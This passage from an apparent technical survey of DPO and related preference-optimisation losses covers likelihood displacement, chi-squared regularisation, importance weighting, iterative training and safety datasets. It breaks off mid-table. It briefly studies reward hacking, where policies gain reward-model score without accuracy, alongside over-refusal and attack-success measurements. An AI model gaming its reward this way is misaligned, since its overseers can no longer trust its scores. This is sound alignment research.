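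The argument that preferred responses should be expected to lose probability is most convincing for open-ended tasks such as summarisation, where the reference model has learned from those responses and many other answers are equally good. A moderate fall is then no reason to stop training. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following. Their warning matters most when acceptable and unacceptable answers are close alternatives, as with Yes and No or refusal and compliance, and when the two responses in a pair are nearly the same. Probability can then easily move from the preferred answer to its opposite.

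### How implicit rewards treat new wording

Whether displacement is harmless depends on how the implicit reward generalises to unseen responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this implicit reward with the explicit reward model of the older pipeline. Both can use the same language model, preference pairs and loss, but the implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, whereas the explicit model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the response.

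In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. After training, the explicit and implicit reward models both ranked all the original responses correctly, including on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit model ranked only about 2% correctly. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had taught the implicit model the wrong order for almost all the paraphrased pairs.

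Probability moves to responses that nobody rated because words compete for it. When training raises the probability of one word at some point in a sentence, it lowers the probability of other words that would fit there, including its synonyms. Lowering the probability of a rejected word has the opposite effect and can make synonyms of the rejected answer more likely. An explicit reward model has no such competition, because it can raise the scores of two responses at once. Paraphrases tend to have similar hidden states, so training the reward model on one also moves the other's score in the same direction.

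A wrong ranking matters more for DPO than for a reward model that only ranks text. DPO's implicit reward is the policy's own log-ratio, so a wrong ranking means that training has shifted probability towards the disagreeing paraphrase relative to the agreeing one.

The result appears to conflict with the one-token experiments, in which training on Yes over No often raised the probability of other forms of "yes". One possible reason is that the two effects act on different parts of the model. Changes to the hidden state can raise the probability of words with related output vectors, while changes to the output vectors make words compete for probability. The theory in the 2025 paper holds the hidden states fixed, so it covers only changes to the output vectors, although the paper's experiments trained the whole model. Neither paper gives a rule for predicting which effect will be stronger.

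The implicit reward's weakness is also specific to changes in wording. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one when they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, but it was about as accurate or more accurate on mathematics and code.

An experiment with Pythia-1B tested another explanation, that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the model has to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The model was trained to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, even though the policy behind the implicit reward never produced a correct route.

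Their theorem explains how this is possible. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the probability of correct answers to grow by a factor of at most 22,000. If that probability starts at 10^−30, it is still negligible after growing that much. A policy can therefore rank its training pairs almost perfectly while nearly all the responses it writes are ones that nobody compared.

### Does the loss shape matter here?

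For a single pair, the shape of f affects how far the policy moves but not the path it takes. The gradient of every margin-based loss is the slope of f times the same direction, the one that increases h. With small steps of plain gradient descent, DPO, IPO and SLiC therefore move the model along the same path at different speeds. If they reach the same h, they have moved the same amount of probability to the same responses, so the theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* covers all three.

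The losses stop training at different points, and a low IPO target or hinge threshold can end it before much displacement occurs. Razin and colleagues found displacement in the one-token experiments when IPO's penalty coefficient was 0.01, but higher coefficients left the log-probabilities almost unchanged. Stopping early also limits what the model learns from the pair.

When there are many pairs, the shape of the loss also determines which pairs have the most influence. If a loss stops pushing on pairs past their target, the remaining updates come from pairs that are harder to separate, which may include the near-identical responses that cause the most displacement. Groups of pairs with high CHES scores led to larger falls in probability under both IPO and DPO, so changing the shape did not remove the problem.

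Using a different divergence penalty replaces the log-ratio in the implicit reward with another function of the probabilities. Lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same factor can then change the margin, which it cannot do with the log-ratio. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for a solution among penalties that discourage driving both probabilities towards zero.

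## Which changes to the loss or the data reduce over-optimisation?

A developer using ordinary DPO can limit over-optimisation by evaluating several checkpoints and keeping the best, or by repeating the run at several values of β. Any new remedy has to beat this baseline. Tang and colleagues found that runs with different β lie on nearly the same curve of quality against KL divergence, so a method that beats DPO at a single β may only have stopped at a better point on that curve. A remedy improves on the baseline if it reaches a higher peak, or if quality holds up long enough that the developer doesn't have to search for the peak. Searching over six values of β takes six training runs, and a judge has to rate responses from every checkpoint.

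### A divergence penalty that grows faster

KL divergence penalises improbable responses only mildly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E[(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1)²], averaged over responses y drawn from π_ref

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, whereas chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 1% to a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples. This response adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence and about 50 to the chi-squared divergence.

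DPO's substitution works for many divergences. If the penalty is the average of f(z) over the reference model's responses, where z = π/π_ref and f is a suitable convex function, the reward equals β f′(z) plus a constant for each prompt. For KL this gives β log z. For the sum of the two penalties it gives β(z + log z), and the resulting loss is called χPO:

L_χPO = −log σ(clip[β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l)])

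The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Chi-squared regularisation alone would not work, because its best policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then cannot be recovered from the policy. A KL term with any positive weight prevents this.

Other divergences can make the problem worse. If the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, the implicit reward becomes −β/z. The earlier table compared two policies with the same DPO loss, and policy 2 halved the preferred response's probability. Under this divergence, policy 2 would have a loss of 0.51 and policy 1 a loss of 0.63, so training would favour the policy that lost more probability.

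#### Why chi-squared gives a guarantee

The argument concerns how far errors in the implicit reward spread. Preference data from the reference model can make the reward accurate on that model's responses, but the policy will give others. Let e(y) be the error on response y. An average over the policy's responses is an average over the reference model's responses weighted by π/π_ref, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives:

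E_π[|e|] ≤ √(C(π) × E_ref[e²]), with C(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

C(π) equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits how wrong the reward can be on the policy's own responses. A KL penalty gives no such limit, because C(π) can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

Huang and colleagues use this to bound how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any comparison policy π*. With n preference pairs and a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most on the order of √(C(π*)/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of rewards and the size of the policy class. The data need to cover only π*, whereas the corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

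The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contain the optimum, and that implicit rewards be bounded. The best β depends on C(π*), which a developer does not know. The bound also contains the factor e^(2R), which is about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5.

Coverage is the most serious limitation for long texts. If a good policy makes each token of a 100-token response 22% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response becomes over 400 million times as likely, and C grows accordingly. χPO's optimum stays much closer to the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, it can make a response at most about 11 times as likely, or about 2.4% more likely per token over 100 tokens. Under KL regularisation, the limit is about 22,000 times.

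#### Four responses and ten comparisons

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. The reference model gives responses A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The policy class allows only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps B and C. Ten comparisons have a 12% chance of including neither B nor C, and training may then settle on the wrong reward function. With β at 0.1, the policies would be:

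| | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| B (reward 1) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C (reward 0) | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| D (reward 0) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods have learned the same wrong reward, but DPO puts almost all of its probability on what that reward favours. DPO also lowers the probability of A, the best response in the data, while χPO raises it.

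Tuning β removes most of this gap. DPO's average reward reaches 0.34 at a β of about 0.55, and χPO's reaches 0.37 at about 0.15. With ten comparisons, χPO's main advantage is that a low β harms it less than it harms DPO. Huang and colleagues show that χPO's advantage over tuned DPO grows with more data, and they use a more elaborate example to rule out every value of β for DPO.

### Keeping probability on the preferred response

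DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Several remedies add a term that depends only on the preferred response.

The simplest is a supervised loss, −α log π(y_w | x), added to DPO's. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), acts only when the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Inside the logistic function, it replaces DPO's log-ratio difference h with:

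h − λ × max(0, log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)))

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead shrink the rejected response's contribution by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L_Shift = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − f × β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The table shows these losses, and χPO, applied to the two policies from the earlier example. Both policies triple the ratio of preferred to rejected probability, but policy 1 raises the preferred response's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, while policy 2 lowers it to 0.1. The settings are β = 0.1, α = 0.1, λ = 5 and f = 0.75.

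| Loss | Before training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| χPO | 0.693 | 0.594 | 0.624 |
| DPO + supervised loss | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.870 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.818 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.648 | 0.661 |

All four alternatives give policy 1 a lower loss than policy 2. With the supervised loss and DPO-Positive, policy 2 also has a higher loss than the untrained model. With χPO and DPO-Shift, its loss is still lower than the untrained model's, so these methods discourage displacement but do not prevent it. χPO's extra term also shrinks towards zero when both probabilities fall far. If the log-ratios of two long responses are −20 and −40, the z terms are about a billionth or less, and χPO behaves like DPO.

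#### What a supervised loss cannot do

Earlier work proved guarantees for DPO with a supervised loss, but only for convex policy classes, in which any mixture of two policies is also in the class. Language models do not satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without it, including in the example with four responses. The version they analyse averages the supervised loss over the reference model's own responses. Responses B and C have the same probability under the reference model, so this loss is the same for the right and the wrong reward function and cannot help to choose between them.

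The term also doesn't depend on where lost probability goes. If every response the reference model gives loses half its probability, the supervised loss rises by 0.69 per response, whether the lost half goes to excellent answers or to nonsense.

DPO-Positive has the same limitation. Its floor, set at the reference model's probability, can also block useful changes, because a preferred response should sometimes lose probability to a better one. The floor makes most sense when the preferred responses are known to be good, as with correct solutions to mathematics problems. Neither method adds much computation, but each adds a setting to tune.

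#### The trade-off in DPO-Shift

Yang and colleagues compare one training step of their loss with one step of DPO from the same weights. With their loss, the preferred response's log-probability changes by an extra (1 − f) × u₁, and a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy changes by an extra (1 − f) × u₂. The sign of u₁ depends on whether the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities point in similar directions. If they do, lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the preferred one's, so lowering the rejected one less strongly helps the preferred one. But this usually separates the two responses less, which makes u₂ negative.

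They estimated both quantities on UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. u₁ was positive for 71.4% of pairs and u₂ was negative for 81.7%. A smaller f therefore usually does more to keep up the preferred response's probability, but it also lowers accuracy more, and they recommend values close to 1. For the 29% of pairs where u₁ was not positive, a smaller f makes the preferred response's probability grow less or fall more. Their trained models beat DPO on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, but this comparison of finished models does not show whether quality declines later in training.

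One of their examples from UltraFeedback suggests a simpler remedy. The question asks for a choice between female and male, and both the preferred and the rejected answer are "Female." If the two texts are identical, DPO's gradients cancel and the pair has no effect. With f below 1, the gradients don't cancel, so DPO-Shift raises the probability of an answer the dataset also marks as rejected.

Developers could remove such pairs, as Razin and colleagues did with the CHES score to prevent the fall in refusals. Filtering needs one pass of the model over the data and doesn't change the loss. DPO-Shift keeps every pair but weakens the penalty on all rejected responses, including those that cause no problems. Filtering is more targeted when near-duplicates are common, but the model loses whatever it could have learned from the removed pairs.

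### Correcting for stale responses

As the policy moves away from the stored responses, developers can reweight the stored pairs, move the reference model or add new responses.

#### Importance weights

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. Nguyen and colleagues apply it by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight:

w = (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) × (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

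If the reference model wrote the stored responses and can produce everything the policy can, the weighted loss has the same average as DPO on fresh responses. The weight has to count as a constant in the gradient, since otherwise the policy could bring the loss to zero by making both responses improbable. Large weights would make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. (Their printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, but a cap requires the minimum.)

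In a test with four possible responses, the gradients of the offline penalty and the true KL divergence pointed in similar directions at high β. At low β, the unweighted penalty's gradient could point against the KL gradient, while the weighted penalty's gradient stayed close to it.

For long responses, the weight mainly determines whether a pair contributes at all. It is 0.75 for policy 1 in the table above and 0.08 for policy 2, but if two full-length responses have log-ratios of −10 and −20, it is about 10⁻¹³ and the pair stops contributing. The best cap tested was about 2.7, so the weights ranged from almost zero to 2.7 and the estimate was no longer unbiased. The method therefore acts like early stopping applied to each pair separately, which halts displacement but does not reverse it.

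This automatic stopping worked well in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier-described experiment on Reddit summaries. With β at 0.01, χPO and the weighted loss avoided the decline seen in DPO and most of its variants. The weighted runs settled at a KL divergence of about 30 without anyone checking quality on held-out prompts. With β at 0.1, the weighted loss reached a higher KL divergence and a higher win rate than competing losses. This is better evidence of a real gain than the result at β = 0.01, where DPO was badly tuned.

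They also compared the methods after one pass through two dialogue datasets with β fixed at 0.05. The first two columns give win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, according to two judges. The others give the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the MT-Bench score out of ten after training on UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed model.

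| Loss | Reward model | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO + supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO + length correction | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

The importance-weighted loss beats DPO in every column, by about three points on Anthropic's data. The supervised loss never beats DPO, and χPO beats it only on AlpacaEval 2. The length correction ranks second when the reward model is the judge and last when GPT-4 is, so a ranking of remedies can depend on the judge. The five losses might also rank differently if each used its own best β.

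The weight adds almost no computation, since DPO already computes all the probabilities in it. But the theory requires responses sampled from the reference model, and many public datasets, including UltraFeedback, contain responses from other models.

#### A moving reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference model follow the policy. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference model every so many steps. A soft update mixes the two sets of weights after every step:

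θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref

One argument for updating the reference model during training is that DPO's loss flattens as margins grow, which makes it hard to recover once the responses in the dataset have started to lose probability. An update brings the margins back to or near zero and restores the loss's curvature. The method does not try to keep the policy near its starting point, and the claim is that the policy can move further away without losing quality.

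Updating the reference model also removes restraint on the policy. After a hard update, every pair again has a gradient weight of 0.5, however well the policy already ranks it. With soft updates at α = 0.6, one of the recommended settings, the reference model trails the policy by less than one training step. The margins then stay near zero, so β and the loss shape have little influence, and the length of the run becomes the main limit on how far the policy moves.

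The results for frequent updates fit this concern. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare 500 outputs with those of ordinary DPO. Hard updates every 512 steps won 47.4% of comparisons and lost 42.0%, but updates every 64 steps won 30.4% and lost 59.6%. Soft updates with α at 0.8 won 19.0% and lost 75.4%.

Larger models gave mixed results. On both datasets, the 6.9-billion-parameter model lost more comparisons to DPO than it won with the recommended soft updates, but won more than it lost with hard updates. With either kind of update, the 12-billion-parameter model won more comparisons than it lost on dialogue and slightly fewer than it lost on summaries.

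The largest gains came from Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. Hard updates raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.2% to 27.7% with DPO, and soft updates raised it from 14.4% to 29.5% with IPO. These runs used α = 0.8 and hard updates every 32 steps. Similar settings had failed on summaries, so a developer cannot carry them over from one task to another. The scores for ordinary DPO and IPO came from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, so the tuning may have differed. On ArenaHard, soft updates raised DPO's score from 15.9% to 21.3%. In the same group's later comparison of losses, ordinary DPO reached 19.0% with the similar Llama 3.1 8B after extensive tuning, so better tuning might explain part of the gain.

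Gorbatovski and colleagues compared fixed and moving reference models by varying β for DPO, IPO and KTO and plotting quality against KL divergence. GPT-4 scored the responses to 150 provocative prompts. At low divergence, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. At higher divergence, the models with a moving reference scored better, and their peak was higher, which tuning β alone would not achieve. The evidence comes from one 2.8-billion-parameter model and a small set of prompts.

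They also repeated the test on a small tree of possible responses. DPO and IPO moved probability to paths outside the data, whereas the versions with a moving reference reduced the probability of those paths. For a single pair, the reference model affects the size of each update but not its direction, so with small steps of plain gradient descent, a moving reference would take the policy along the same trajectory, only further. The improvement may come from going further or from the optimiser, so the test does not establish the proposed mechanism.

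The method also can't compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and reuse them throughout training. A soft-updated reference model has to stay in memory and process every batch, and a hard-updated one needs new log-probabilities after each update.

#### Training on fresh responses

Iterative DPO replaces the stored responses with new ones from the current policy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a separate preference model on the stored pairs. The current policy then writes several responses to each new prompt, the preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. This cycle repeats with further prompts. If probability has moved to responses that nobody rated, the policy will generate some of them in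 the next round, and the preference model can mark them as rejected.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with offline DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Pythia 2.8B, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Each of three rounds used a third of the prompts and eight responses per prompt. The average win rate was 41.2% after the first round, 61.8% after the second and 72.7% after the third, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Training took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

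Training on fresh responses brings back the older pipeline's weakness, because the policy now learns from an imperfect model's judgements. When 45% of the original labels were flipped, iterative DPO got worse with every round and ended at 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still finished ahead, at 54.4% against 49.1%. In the earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues, online training also eventually over-optimised, although it peaked higher than offline training. Iterative training is therefore the best-supported candidate for beating tuned offline DPO, provided that the judging model is reliable.

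#### Penalising the reference model's own answer

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds only one new response per prompt, the one that the reference model produces when it always picks the most likely next token. The method is called DPOP, an abbreviation that other papers use for DPO-Positive. Its loss is:

L = L_DPO + λ × max(0, log π(y_l | x) − log π(y_w | x)) × L_pen

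L_pen falls as the average log-probability of the reference model's answer falls. The middle factor is held constant when computing the gradient. It turns the penalty on only while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

The idea fits the squeezing effect from the previous section, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability to the most likely one. The reference model's top answer is a good guess at where that probability would go. But the method doesn't check whether that answer is bad, and Sun leaves open how to tell a harmful answer from an acceptable one. The switch also compares total log-probabilities, so it will often turn the penalty on just because the preferred response is longer.

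On AlpacaEval 2, the method's length-corrected win rate was 46.4% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 41.8% for DPO and 44.0% for SimPO. With Gemma 2 9B it was 78.2%, compared with 66.9% for DPO and 73.1% for SimPO. Sun reports the settings that scored best on this benchmark, which favours a method with more settings to search. The fifth-best setting for Llama scored 43.5%, slightly below SimPO. Sun reports only final win rates, not how they changed during training, so the results show better chat scores but not whether the method reduces over-optimisation. The method adds a moderate amount of computation, because it needs one generated answer per prompt, stored before training, and an extra pass through the policy for that answer.

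### Softer labels

DPO trains the policy as if each preference label were certain. A separate reward model trained on the same labels usually assigns less extreme probabilities, and distillation trains the policy to match those probabilities for each pair.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proposed a version for rewards, which fits the policy's margin m to the reward model's score gap by least squares:

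L_distil = (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)²

Zhang and colleagues distil probabilities. If p is the preference model's probability that y_w is better, their method, DP3O, mixes it with the original label to get a target q:

q = α + (1 − α)p

L_DP3O = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With α below 1, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, log(q / (1 − q)). At α = 0, that margin is 0.2 when the preference model's confidence is 55% and 2.9 when it is 95%. Above that margin, the gradient reduces it, as in IPO, except that each pair has its own target. At α = 0, both distillation losses are lowest when the margin equals the reward model's score gap, and they differ only in how they weight errors.

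The method depends on the preference model being more accurate than the policy's implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues trained both from the same starting model on the same pairs, and the separate model's probabilities were closer to the gold model's. When they flipped labels at random, the implicit reward could memorise the flipped labels completely, while the separate model stayed at chance. This supports the earlier argument that an underfitted reward model restrains the policy, and distillation restores that restraint in offline training. Using an implicit reward as the teacher instead gave worse results.

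In the same experiment as iterative DPO, the average win rates and training times were:

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| Reward distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO, but with the original labels it is nearly five points behind. Its clearest advantage is with noisy labels, where it beats both DPO and iterative DPO. All runs used a β of 0.05 and one pass through the data. Since softer targets restrain the policy, a higher β might give DPO some of the same benefit, but the experiment does not test this.

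The gains were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, with the length correction, DP3O scored 17.6% with Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO. Both methods lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46.3% before preference training to 38.7% after DPO and 43.3% after DP3O.

Distillation sets a sensible margin for each pair but does not control which responses gain probability. Like DPO's, its loss depends only on the margin, so it is the same for policy 1 and policy 2. The preference model could score responses outside the dataset, but DP3O uses it only on the stored pairs.

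### Can a strong penalty cause trouble later?

Raising β is the simplest protection against over-optimisation, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it backfires if reinforcement learning follows. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then used reinforcement learning to train each model on mathematics problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and compared that score with the share of correct answers. Their measure of reward hacking adds up the periods in which reward is ahead of accuracy, with both taken relative to their starting values. It rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

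Three values of β are very weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation as statistically significant, but three values in random order would give the same correlation one time in six. They also derive a recommended β from a curve with three free parameters, which they acknowledge automatically fits the three points exactly.

In the proposition for the proposed mechanism, a higher β makes the policy less varied, as measured by its entropy, but in the proof, entropy rises with β. The measured entropies were almost the same for all three models, at 0.81 to 0.82.

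Changing β also changed the penalty in the reinforcement learning stage, which was proportional to β, so the differences could come from that stage and not from DPO. The measure is also unstable. For the lowest β, the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy swung to about −3 million, and the total ignores negative values. A fair test would give all the models the same penalty in the second stage and use more values of β, including those around 0.1 that developers commonly choose.

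## How do the losses compare on safety preference data?

A model over-optimised on safety data can give unsafe answers, refuse harmless requests or answer everything badly. The failure depends on the loss, the preference pairs, the starting model and the training settings, and few studies hold the last three fixed when comparing losses.

### Two datasets and three measures

Most of this research uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry has a prompt and two responses, with labels for which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. According to *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024), the safety labels cover 14 kinds of risk, while the helpfulness labels cover clarity, relevance and overall quality.

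Helpfulness and safety rankings can conflict. If a user asks how to break into a car, the more helpful response may give clear instructions, while the safer one may refuse. DPO, IPO and SLiC need a single preferred response, so a developer has to combine the two labels before training.

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, often called HH-RLHF, contains about 160,000 pairs with one label each. The label does not show whether the preferred response is safe, so a developer cannot use it to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful.

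Three measures are common. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer, and some papers report its complement, the safety rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, usually measured on XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The third measure is the quality of answers to ordinary requests, typically scored by a judge model.

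Each measure is misleading on its own. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and a model that writes gibberish can do well on both attack success and over-refusal. Scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Wachi and colleagues noticed that judging helpfulness on harmful prompts gave safety-trained models higher scores than a human reader would. They therefore used 129 ordinary prompts to measure helpfulness and 83 harmful ones to measure safety.

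### Which pairs should the loss see?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed how much the choice of pairs matters in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained Llama 2 7B on the SafeRLHF data, preferring the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then scored the results with the dataset's own reward and cost models. The table gives helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model that the dataset's creators released.

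| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, first round | −3.22 | 86.7% |
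| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | +4.47 | 99.6% |

The extra fine-tuning brought the reference model closer to the stored responses, as the DPO paper recommends. This raised safety by 16 points without changing the loss function. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe then improved both measures. Such pairs teach the model to prefer one harmful response to another and contain no safe response for training to make more likely.

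Removing pairs in which both responses were safe raised safety again but lowered helpfulness by over five points. Those pairs were the only ones with a helpfulness label. The safety gain fits the earlier finding that training on pairs in which both responses are refusals can make a model refuse less often.

Iterative DPO reached 99.7% on safety in the second round and matched PPO from then on. This version used the latest model as the reference model for the next round. Its helpfulness stayed about seven points below that of PPO started from the same fine-tuned model. Iterative DPO also came between ordinary DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF, where a separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Those scores measure overall preference and do not separate safety from helpfulness.

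*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a similar benefit from fine-tuning before DPO. Its method trains a small add-on that makes an old model behave like a safer one. DPO alone, with β at 0.1, made the output safer but degraded the text, while fine-tuning followed by DPO gave safe and fluent answers.

### SafeDPO: swap, discard and widen

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start with a strict version of the RLHF objective, in which the policy may never give an unsafe response, and use it to derive a rule for choosing pairs. They assign every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability, provided the reference model gives enough probability to safe responses on every prompt.

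The rule starts from the helpfulness label:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

This gives much the same data as Xu and colleagues had after removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Their improvement from 71.8% to 80.8% is therefore an early test of the rule on a different starting model.

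SafeDPO adds a safety margin, Δ, on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response:

L_SafeDPO = −log σ(m − Δ) for those pairs, and −log σ(m) for pairs of two safe responses

Here m is the usual margin. If Δ were 5, a mixed pair would start with a gradient weight of 0.993 instead of 0.5, and its weight would fall to 0.5 only when m reached 5. With β at 0.1, that requires a log-ratio difference of 50.

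Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the optimum, but this holds only because the optimal margin on a mixed pair is already infinite. Likewise, β does not affect DPO's optimum when preferences are certain. A real run stops long before the optimum, and at that point Δ strongly affects how far the policy has moved. *BSO* (2026) describes the margin Δ as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective.

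Kim and colleagues start their experiments from a model fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, and test models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In a conference presentation, they summarise the results as near-perfect safety "at the cost of conservativeness".

### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, offer the broadest recent comparison, with eight models and all three measures. They also propose a loss of their own. They argue that training rarely reaches the optimum, so the gradient matters more than the minimum. They therefore chose the gradient first and worked back to the loss:

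L_Suan = −log σ(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ) + β × Σ log cosh(½ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))

The sum covers the preferred and the rejected response. The τ here is unrelated to the one in IPO.

Like the original SLiC, the first term compares plain log-probabilities, and it applies a logistic function to their difference. SimPO subtracts its target margin inside the logistic function, but Suan adds τ, so the gradient shrinks sooner. With τ at 1, a pair whose responses are equally probable has a gradient weight of 0.27. If the preferred response is e times as probable as the other, the weight is 0.12.

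The second term pulls each response's probability separately towards its value under the reference model. The strength of the pull is β × (σ(log(π / π_ref)) − ½), which never exceeds 0.05 when β is 0.1. The push from the first term falls to 0.05 once the preferred response is about seven times as probable as the rejected one, so a badly misranked pair would settle near that ratio if the model could adjust the two log-probabilities freely. With the same β, DPO's weight falls to 0.05 only when training has multiplied the ratio by about six trillion.

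Because the second term treats the responses separately, Suan gives different losses to the two policies that have the same DPO loss. With τ at 1 and β at 0.1, the loss is 0.169 before training, 0.067 for policy 1 and 0.101 for policy 2. Policy 1, which makes the preferred response more likely, has the lower loss, but policy 2 still has a lower loss than the untrained model, as it does under χPO and DPO-Shift. In a training run with Gemma 2, the preferred responses lost much of their probability under DPO and SafeDPO, while Suan largely prevented this.

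#### The experiment

Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight pretrained models on Alpaca, then trained each for one pass on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, SafeDPO, IPO and Suan. To save memory, they compressed the models' weights to four bits and trained small adapters on top. A judge model, Flow-Judge, scored quality from 1 to 5. The table averages the paper's results over the eight models.

| Measure | Benchmark | Fine-tuned | DPO | SafeDPO | IPO | Suan |
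|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | MaliciousInstruct | 45.7% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| | HarmBench | 39.6% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 26.3% | 11.6% |
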